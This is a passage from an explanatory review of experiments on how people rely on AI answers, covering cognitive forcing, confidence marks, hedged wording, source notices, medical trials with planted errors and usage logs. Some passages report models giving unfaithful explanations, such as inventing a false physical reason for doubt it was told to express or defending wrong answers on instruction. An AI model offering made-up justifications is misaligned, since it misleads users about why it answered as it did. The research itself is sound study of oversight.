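| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right choices when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

(The last row follows approximately from the published averages and the AI's 75% accuracy.)

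Cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance (p = .003) but did not make people more accurate overall. They caught more of the AI's errors but also rejected some of its correct answers. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the two changes nearly cancelled out.

On these figures, d′ rose from about 0.22 to 0.49 and the criterion from −0.47 to −0.20. People seem to have become less ready to accept the AI's suggestions and somewhat better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The increase in d′ is uncertain, because Buçinca and colleagues didn't test it and one of the figures behind it is approximate. Even with forcing, people did far worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI.

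The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another in this experiment, so asking people for their own answer first may work as well as making them wait 30 seconds.

To see who benefited, Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, a trait reflecting how much someone enjoys demanding mental work. Over-reliance fell significantly in the high group, from 77% to 57%, but the low group's drop from 50% to 37% was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing could widen the gap between the groups, but they didn't test whether the two improvements differed. When the AI was wrong, the low group also chose the right ingredient more often (26%, up from 9%), almost as large a gain as in the high group (29%, up from 8%). The gap appears mainly in the stricter measure, which also required the best replacement and on which only the high group improved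 significantly.

On 5-point scales, people rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but they didn't want to use the system significantly less (3.62 against 3.78). Only the high group, which may have gained the most from the forcing designs, liked and trusted them significantly less.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies cognitive forcing functions to AI-assisted writing. It summarises the earlier result as better "objective decision quality" but lower usability. Decisions improved only when the AI was wrong.

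### Marking doubtful figures

Language models assign a probability to each word or number they write, and an interface can use these probabilities to mark possible errors. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested such marks on people judging which of two cars had more cargo space relative to its length.

In a first experiment without marks, 90 people compared five pairs of cars using either a search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. On four pairs, the AI users were about as accurate as the search users (95% against 92%) and took about half as long (1.6 minutes against 3.4). On the fifth, the tool tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down, and only 47% of AI users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search users. The wrong figure was suspiciously small, but nobody who saw it asked the tool about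 it again.

The second experiment had 120 participants and used the older GPT-3, because OpenAI didn't make the newer model's probabilities available. One group saw plain text. Another saw numbers in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third saw only the red marks. When the tool was wrong, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 58% of those with both colours (p < .01) and 53% of those with red only (p = .02). When it was right, accuracy was high in all three groups, so the marks didn't noticeably lead people to reject right answers.

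The marks worked by prompting people to ask again. Among people with marks who began by asking for the full comparison, 15 of 31 asked a useful follow-up question when the tool was wrong, compared with 5 of 24 for an earlier pair when it was right. Without marks, 2 of 19 did so in either case. People with marks therefore checked more when the tool was wrong, though this took some extra time. They may also have enjoyed the tool less, rating it an average of 3.7 out of 5 for both colours, compared with 4.2 for plain text (p = .06).

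The study tested the marks under unusually good conditions, because the researchers had given the model the true measurements for every query except the first one about the last pair. Correct figures therefore usually came with high probabilities, and anyone who asked a second time got the correct figure. An ordinary model can give a false figure a high probability and repeat it when asked again.

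Bo and colleagues marked improbable words in advice from GPT-4o, which mainly made people accept less of the advice. Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that a model's probabilities may not match how often it is right, and that training on people's preferences can worsen the mismatch.

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Most users don't see a model's probabilities and have to judge its confidence from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues measured how much information this loses. In their experiments, 301 people each answered 40 questions about how likely a model's answer was to be right. The explanations were generated after the answers.

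Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but people who read the ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 or 0.60. If confidence is normally distributed, as in signal detection theory, those scores correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and 0.3 for the readers. The explanations conveyed little of the useful information in the models' probabilities about which answers were wrong.

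In a second set of experiments, 179 people saw explanations whose wording ranged from "I am sure" to "I am not sure". Some were long, some were short, and some gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers when the wording expressed more certainty. Long explanations also made people more confident, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (0.54, compared with 0.57 for the bare statements). Both scores were close to guessing, partly because the researchers had varied the wording without regard to the model's actual confidence.

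Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the explanation's wording happened to match the model's confidence. People who read these explanations distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people who read ordinary explanations. The result is promising, but it comes from selecting cases afterwards. Nobody in the experiment used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn to take "I am not sure" more seriously, or might stop noticing it.

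Better discrimination also didn't make people's own answers to multiple-choice questions more accurate, even when the wording matched the model's confidence. Across all these questions, people agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. The formula's k was low because participants could sense that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it.

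Adjusting the wording can also create new unfaithful explanations. Asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, the model correctly answered that they have the same velocity. Told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. The model made up a physical reason for the doubt it was told to express. If an assistant used such wording only when its confidence was low, "I am not sure" would be accurate, but the reason it gave could still be false.

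Expressions of doubt may reduce over-reliance more when the system phrases them in the first person. In a 2024 experiment, Kim, Liao and co-authors had people answer medical questions using a search engine based on a language model. Some of its answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") and others impersonally ("It's not clear, but..."). First-person doubt made people agree with the system less often and answer more accurately. Impersonal doubt had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

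The gain in accuracy may not reflect better discrimination, because accepting fewer answers also raises accuracy if a system is wrong often enough.

### Describing where a system fails

Cabrera and co-authors showed people descriptions of how well a system did on particular groups of fake reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. People caught more errors and also relied on the system more where it was more accurate. Simply accepting fewer of its answers couldn't have produced both changes, so this is stronger evidence that people got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than a fall in over-reliance alone would be.

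The possible gain from telling users which inputs are risky depends on how unevenly errors are distributed. Suppose a system is right about 95% of clear photographs and 60% of blurred ones. Ignoring its answers on blurred photographs loses three right answers for every two wrong ones avoided, while ignoring them on clear photographs loses 19 for every one. A user who knows which photographs are risky can therefore avoid errors while losing far fewer right answers.

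Someone also has to identify the model's weaknesses first, which is easier for a bird classifier than for an assistant that answers questions on any subject. Each new version may have different weaknesses.

### Showing whether an answer has a source

Sources can make answers easier to check, as in the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues, where they reduced acceptance of wrong answers. They can also be informative before anyone opens them, because an answer without one stands out. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and writes its answer from them.

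Participants saw two responses to the same question and said which they trusted more. The better response drew on relevant passages. The poorer one covered only one aspect of the subject or came from the model's memory, without documents. Participants then saw the same pair again with one of three truthful additions and chose again:

- Source attribution: a list of supporting passages, or a notice that the response had no traceable origin.
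- Factual grounding: links from each statement to its source, or a notice that nobody could reliably check the claims.
- Information coverage: a note that the response was broad, or a list of what it might have missed.

People trusted the better response more in 84 of 300 comparisons without these additions and in 165 with them. In 69 cases, they switched from the poorer response to the better one. Grounding caused 27 of these switches, source attribution 23 and coverage 19. The paper's introduction says that source attribution had the strongest effect, but grounding had the highest count. The differences are too small to rank the three.

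Participants clearly got better at telling the responses apart, but with the additions they didn't have to do much of the judging themselves. Labeling a response as having no traceable origin amounts almost to saying that the other one is better, and participants saw this notice just before the researchers asked them the same question again. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 60% of the data. Participants reported their trust but didn't have to act on either response, so the experiment doesn't measure reliance or how many right answers people would have rejected.

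Several participants ignored sources when they thought the question was a matter of taste, such as which Marvel film is best. Others preferred the poorer response because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

Companies may be reluctant to display the most effective notices. Blanchard and colleagues think an organisation's chatbot is unlikely to disclose unprompted that it has no data behind an answer. Companies are more likely to accept a list of sources under good answers, but if the other answers carry no notice, users have to notice for themselves that the sources are missing.

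### Checking an answer without learning its cause

In the maze experiments, a path that reached the exit without crossing a wall proved that the exit was right. It didn't show how a system had chosen the exit, because the researchers had decided on each suggestion themselves and drawn a path to fit it. People could still check the answer by following the path, which was all they needed to solve the maze.

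The other features also don't show what produced the answer. People who answer first can compare their view with the system's, but this doesn't tell them how the system reached its answer. A red mark on a figure means that the model gave it a low probability, but doesn't show what led the model to it. A linked passage can support a claim that the model would have made without it.

In the blood vessels example, where naming a professor changed the model's answer, a link to an anatomy page would help the reader reject the wrong answer but wouldn't reveal that the professor's opinion had caused it.

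Features based on the model's confidence could fail in this case, because the model calculates its probabilities from the whole prompt. If the professor's opinion made the wrong answer more probable, an assistant whose wording matched its confidence would also sound more confident in that answer.

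## When laboratory findings do not carry over to AI assistants

In most experiments on AI explanations, people spent a single session answering someone else's questions, often with a system that was wrong half the time. People who use an AI assistant at home or at work are in a very different position. Blanchard and colleagues note that there are still few direct studies of how people doubt, check and use false answers from organisations' chatbots in real settings. Until there are more, the best available method is to consider each difference between experiments and ordinary use separately and judge which way it is likely to shift the results.

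### When far fewer answers are wrong

Experimenters often make half of a system's answers wrong to measure responses to right and wrong answers equally well. Kim and colleagues did this in their trivia experiment, and acknowledge that their fictional assistant, Theta, was much less accurate than real ones. Participants' acceptance rates can still show what effect explanations would have at other levels of accuracy.

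When Theta gave no sources, people accepted 67.2% of right answers and 78.2% of wrong ones without an explanation, and 78.2% and 82.8% with one. Each question had two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer gave the right one. Let p now stand for the share of an assistant's answers that are right, and assume that the acceptance rates stay the same whatever p is. People then end up with the right answer this often:

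- Without an explanation: 0.672p + 0.218(1 − p)
- With an explanation: 0.782p + 0.172(1 − p)

The second figure minus the first is 0.156p − 0.046, so explanations raise overall accuracy once p exceeds about 0.30. For 1,000 answers, the results are:

| Assistant's accuracy | People right, no explanation | People right, explanation | Wrong answers accepted, no explanation | Wrong answers accepted, explanation |
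|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33.2% | 32.5% | 587 of 750 | 621 of 750 |
| 50% | 44.5% | 47.7% | 391 of 500 | 414 of 500 |
| 95% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 39 of 50 | 41 of 50 |

With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, explanations lead people to accept about 105 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones. The explanations do more harm than good only if accepting a wrong answer is at least 45 times as bad as rejecting a right one. A difference that large is unlikely for trivia but quite possible for the dose of a dangerous drug. With an assistant that is right half the time, explanations do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is at least 2.4 times as bad.

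Explanations look less useful when people also have sources. By the same method, adding an explanation to Theta's sources raises overall accuracy only when p exceeds about 0.57. At 95% accuracy, people would accept about 34 of the 50 wrong answers with sources alone and about 38 if they also had an explanation.

The assumption of fixed acceptance rates is almost certainly wrong. In the table, people with the 95% accurate assistant are right at most 75% of the time, although they would be right 95% of the time if they accepted every answer. Regular users of such an assistant would learn to accept most of its answers, with or without explanations, and would have less reason to check them. If they accepted 98% of its wrong answers, they would accept 49 wrong answers per 1,000 answers, compared with about 400 at 50% accuracy. Experiments in which half the answers are wrong therefore probably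 understate the share of wrong answers that people accept, but greatly overstate the number.

Errors in laboratory studies may also differ from those assistants make in use. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to defend wrong answers, and some of its defenses contradicted themselves. An accurate assistant makes its mistakes mostly on hard questions, and Zhu and colleagues found that errors by the most accurate models tended to be among the hardest to catch.

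### Conversations instead of scripted replies

Scripted replies might exaggerate over-reliance, because people in ordinary use can question an answer that seems odd. Kim and colleagues ran a preliminary study in which 16 people talked freely with ChatGPT. Participants then repeated their three questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT it was wrong. They gave the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. In the other three, they changed a wrong answer to the right one, and in two of these ChatGPT had given the right answer the second time.

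Kim and colleagues conclude that follow-up prompts did not make people more accurate. But only about 11 of the original answers were wrong, and people corrected three of them after asking again, which is a modest sign that follow-up prompts can help. More often, the prompts made people surer of the answer they already had, with confidence rising in 19 cases and falling in 8.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested free conversation on a much larger scale. Across their experiments, 1,372 people attempted puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the intuitive answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

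Participants could consult GPT-4o about each puzzle as much as they liked, or not at all. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the intuitive wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short rationale each time. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.6. People were right 45.8% of the time without the assistant, 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

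The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, because many people would have given the intuitive answer anyway. A better measure is the drop in accuracy, which was 14.3 percentage points with wrong advice, even though people asked for the advice on only 52.8% of those puzzles. If the advice affected only the people who asked for it, asking lowered their chance of a right answer by about 27 percentage points.

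Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. But their main measures record whether people adopted the answer, which doesn't distinguish someone who read the rationale carefully and found it convincing from someone who never read it. Asking the AI again was also less likely to help than it would be with an ordinary assistant, because hidden instructions fixed its answer in the study.

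In a real conversation, users also have to decide what to tell the assistant, a problem that doesn't show up when replies are scripted. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had 1,298 adults in the UK act out medical scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to list conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide how urgently to seek help. Three groups talked with a language model, and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

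The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss occurred partly because users left out necessary information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

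The second loss occurred between the conversation and the user's answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. Users again had trouble telling right suggestions from wrong ones, in a setting much closer to ordinary use than a trivia quiz. But here they also dropped many of the model's correct suggestions, which an experimenter looking only for over-reliance would miss.

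People who used their normal methods had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people who used a model. The groups did not differ significantly in judging urgency, and about 43% of those judgments were right.

Participants in this study did not have the headache described in their written scenario. A real patient knows more about the symptoms than the scenario contains and has more reason to keep asking. The models date from 2024, and one that asked better questions might get more of the necessary information. The result still shows that a model's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how accurate its users will be.

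### People's own questions

People who ask an assistant about their own contract or child often have information the assistant lacks, care about the result and can look elsewhere. They should therefore over-rely on the assistant less often than participants in experiments with invented questions. Kim and colleagues, for example, asked participants not to search the internet.

Shaw and Nave tested the effect of payment and feedback in an experiment with 450 people. One group earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. When these people consulted the assistant, they followed 92.2% of its right answers and 57.7% of its wrong ones. People without payment or feedback followed 87.6% and 80.0%. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was therefore higher with payment and feedback,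 at 1.2 compared with about 0.3. The criterion, which measures their overall tendency to follow the assistant, differed much less, at −0.81 compared with −1.00.

This is a large improvement, but people with payment and feedback also did much better on a puzzle without the assistant (64.2% right, compared with 42.4%). They seem to have worked harder at the puzzles, which would have helped them recognise a wrong answer. Their accuracy still depended heavily on the assistant. It was 35.5 percentage points higher when the assistant was set to be right than when it was set to be wrong, compared with a gap of 37.8 points among people without payment or feedback.

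The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. This matters because users of an assistant often have money at stake but get no feedback. Someone who follows bad advice about a pension may care a great deal about the result and not find out for twenty years that the advice was bad.

Many users are also in a hurry. In another experiment by Shaw and Nave, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy by about 13 points among people who could consult the assistant. The limit did not significantly change how much more often they followed right advice than wrong advice.

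Experiments can also make people more suspicious than they would normally be. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each answer was right, and Park and colleagues asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Blanchard and colleagues point out that people who are trying to complete a task seldom stop to judge whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. Experiments that ask for this judgment probably understate over-reliance in ordinary use.

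Being watched may also make people check sources more often. Participants in one study by Kim and colleagues clicked sources 63.8% of the time while thinking aloud as a researcher watched over a video call. In the team's online experiment, the rate was 25.8%. The two studies also differed in their questions and participants, but the rate for people who use an assistant alone is probably closer to the second figure.

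Usage logs show what people do when researchers haven't set them a task. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* covers 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai, the company's own assistant. Users questioned the model's reasoning in 15.8% of the conversations and checked important facts in 8.7%. They noticed that the model might be missing context in 20.3%, and asked for changes or built on earlier replies in 85.7%.

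According to Anthropic, users were 5.6 times as likely to question the reasoning in conversations where they refined the output as in those where they didn't. Together with the overall rate, this implies questioning rates of about 18% and 3%. The difference doesn't show that refining an answer makes people more critical, because someone who reads one reply and leaves has no chance to object in writing, even if they immediately check it on another website.

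For the same reason, 8.7% is a minimum for how often people check facts. The figures also don't show how many of the unquestioned answers were wrong. If most were right, a low rate of questioning could be sensible. The logs are good evidence that users seldom challenge an assistant within the conversation, but we can't calculate a rate of over-reliance from them.

### One session and months of use

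Regular users can learn over time where an assistant fails, but they can also stop paying attention. A single-session experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

Anthropic has some evidence that users learn with experience. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026) reports the company's finding, from more than a million conversations, that experienced users get better results. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told Axios that people can develop skills that help them get more out of a model. The Decoder also reports that results improve the longer people have used the model. Part of this could be selection, since people who get poor results may stop using the assistant. Users could also get better results without catching more errors, if they write clearer requests and receive fewer wrong answers but still accept every wrong answer that remains.

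Some evidence also points to the opposite effect. Shaw and Nave cite research by Budzyń and co-authors on physicians who used AI during endoscopy, which suggests that repeatedly deferring to a system can make people perform worse without it. A user who loses skill this way would also become worse at recognising the system's mistakes.

The same uncertainty applies to interface features. Users might learn what a red mark or an expression of doubt means, which would make it more useful than it was in a ten-minute experiment. Or they might get used to it and pay less attention, as researchers fear they do with warnings.

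### Professionals and crowdworkers

Many researchers recruit crowdworkers, who are paid small sums to do short tasks online. These workers may know little about the subject, so their results could overstate how often professionals accept wrong answers in their own field.

Professionals can be misled. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the 2025 trial in Pakistan, mentioned earlier, of 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training. They had 75 minutes for six cases and could use GPT-4o as well as their normal diagnostic resources. For 22 of them, the recommendations contained planted errors in three of the cases.

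Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group.

These averages include the three cases without errors. If the flawed recommendations did no harm in those cases, and all six were about equally hard, physicians were right in roughly 62% of the cases where ChatGPT's advice was wrong. That is much lower than 90.5%, but far higher than the 17% to 32% that trivia participants managed when Theta was wrong. The minority who didn't consult ChatGPT may also have been protected from its errors.

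The paper attributes the whole difference to automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, but the design doesn't support this. Physicians in the comparison group received correct advice on the same three cases, so part of the difference may be the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. A group without AI recommendations would have separated these two effects.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians saw recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the design repeated the earlier experiment, but one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. Each case's rating was an average from three language models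 of different families. Physicians shown this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who were not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The result suggests that warnings about particular answers can work for professionals too. This warning system would probably work less well in practice, though. Researchers had planted the errors, so the other models had a good chance of spotting them. With errors that arise naturally, the other models may make the same mistakes and so miss them.

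Radiologists in a larger experiment were harder to mislead. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 radiologists in the US diagnose 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. Some had no AI support. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats, and the researchers left the model's natural errors in place:

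- Standard output: one diagnosis, with little or no explanation.
- Step-by-step: one diagnosis, with the reasons for it set out in order.
- Differential diagnosis: the five most likely conditions, with a short justification for each.

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, a step-by-step explanation made radiologists no more likely to accept the diagnosis. They followed it 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% with the standard output. With a differential diagnosis of five conditions, they chose the wrong condition at the top of the list 80.0% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five feels complete, so physicians stop looking for other possibilities.

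Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were also the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the standard output. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists being better able to assess the model's diagnoses. But better advice is a simpler explanation for much of the 7.2-point difference, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made its diagnoses more accurate (80% right, compared with 75%).

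The advantage remained significant when the researchers adjusted for whether the model was right, but not when they looked only at cases where the model was either right in every format or wrong in every format. The acceptance rates for wrong diagnoses are also uncertain, because the model got only four to seven of the 20 cases wrong, depending on the format.

Together, the medical studies suggest that crowdworkers accept wrong answers more often than experts do in their own field. The finding that fourth-year medical students followed little of ChatGPT's advice is consistent with this. But people often consult an assistant because they lack expertise in the subject, as when a radiologist asks about tax law. Crowdworkers may be a fair substitute for these users.

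People who use assistants heavily may be easier to mislead than the average participant. In Shaw and Nave's experiment on time pressure, people who consulted the assistant on at least two puzzles scored 4.44 on a scale of trust in AI, compared with 3.45 for those who consulted it less. In their first experiment, people with higher trust were more likely to follow the assistant's wrong answers. When a study gives everyone the same AI advice, its average includes people who would never have asked for it.

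### Heatmaps, highlights and language

Many early experiments tested explanations very different from an assistant's. Some used heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected a system's output. Others used highlighted words, boxes drawn around parts of a picture or lists of the facts behind a score. These formats are meant to describe the system itself. Spitzer and colleagues note that medical studies of visual annotations have mainly looked at tasks that involve finding something in an image, such as a lesion.

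A heatmap shows a radiologist where to look, but an explanation in words can also argue for what is there and include invented facts as support. Studies of older formats therefore probably understate how persuasive an assistant's explanations are, and they can't show whether people notice bad logic. The tweet experiment, in which highlighted words lowered trust, is weak evidence about how fluent paragraphs affect trust.

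Explanations in ordinary language also make it harder to tell a justification for an answer from an account of what produced it. In Kim and colleagues' preliminary study, nine of the 16 people who talked with ChatGPT took its explanations as somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Some said the step-by-step form gave them this impression, and others said the sources did. Three participants, all of whom knew language models well, firmly rejected the idea.

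The usual comparison between an answer with an explanation and one without also makes less sense for assistants, because language models rarely give a bare answer unless asked. In the trivia experiment, 28 of the 308 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one said that the lack of an explanation made the answer "too hard to trust". Part of the measured effect of explanations may therefore come from the oddly curt replies in the comparison group. Designers would learn more from comparing two explanations that an assistant might really give.

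### Supervising longer pieces of work

In almost all of the experiments, people judged one answer at a time. Assistants also write programs and long documents and carry out multi-step tasks, and the user then has to judge the work as a whole.

The more decisions an assistant makes during a task, the more likely the task is to contain a mistake. Suppose it makes 40 decisions and each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. About one task in three therefore contains a mistake, which puts the user closer to the position of the laboratory participants, but with far more text to check. Experiments on single answers probably understate how many errors such a user misses, because finding one wrong decision among 40 takes much more effort than judging one answer.

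Some work is easier to check than this suggests. Failing tests reveal a mistake in a program without anyone reading the code, and an assistant may find and correct its own errors as it works. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the task.

The available evidence comes from usage logs. About 12.3% of the conversations in Anthropic's index produced what the company calls artifacts, such as code, documents or interactive tools. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output makes users less likely to check for errors* reports that the share of conversations in which users checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower when there were artifacts, and the share in which they questioned the reasoning was 3.1 points lower. Combined with the overall rates, this implies that users checked facts in about 5.5% of conversations with artifacts and 9.2% of the others.

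The two kinds of conversation also involve different tasks, which could explain the difference that the article's title attributes to polish. Someone who asks for a web page can see whether it works and has few facts to verify. Users may also check a document after downloading it, which the logs wouldn't record. The figures are consistent with the concern that people inspect finished-looking work less carefully, but they don't show that its appearance is the reason.

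### Which findings are likely to carry over

Shaw described the puzzle experiments as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of AI use (PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*). That description also fits most of this research. A finding is more likely to apply to assistants if researchers have observed it with naturally occurring errors or in free conversation, and if it doesn't depend on how often the system is wrong.

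The findings most likely to carry over are these:

- Readers can't tell from the text alone whether an explanation gives the real cause of an answer. That holds however much they care or know about the subject.
- People who lack the knowledge to check an answer are poor at telling right from wrong suggestions. This appeared with scripted trivia answers and again when people talked freely with models about medical scenarios.
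- Evidence that is quick to check helps people catch errors, provided that they look at it. The benefit comes from what the evidence contains, which is the same outside the laboratory, but the share of people who look will vary widely.
- A signal that a particular answer is doubtful helps more than a reminder that any answer may be wrong. The physicians' traffic lights support this, though the size of the benefit depends on how well the signal picks out natural errors.

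These findings are the least likely to carry over:

- Any specific rate of over-reliance. It depends on how often the system is wrong, how the researchers chose the questions and whether people would have made the same mistake alone.
- Claims that explanations leave people better or worse off overall. With fixed acceptance rates, the answer can change with the system's accuracy alone, and real users would change their acceptance rates too.
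- Rankings of explanation formats. They rest on small groups or a handful of wrong answers, and a format that suits a radiologist may not suit a patient.
- The effects of warnings, confidence marks and similar features after one session. Nobody has followed users long enough to know whether these effects grow or fade.
- Changes in trust caused by heatmaps, highlights or boxes. These formats lack the arguments that make an assistant's explanations persuasive.
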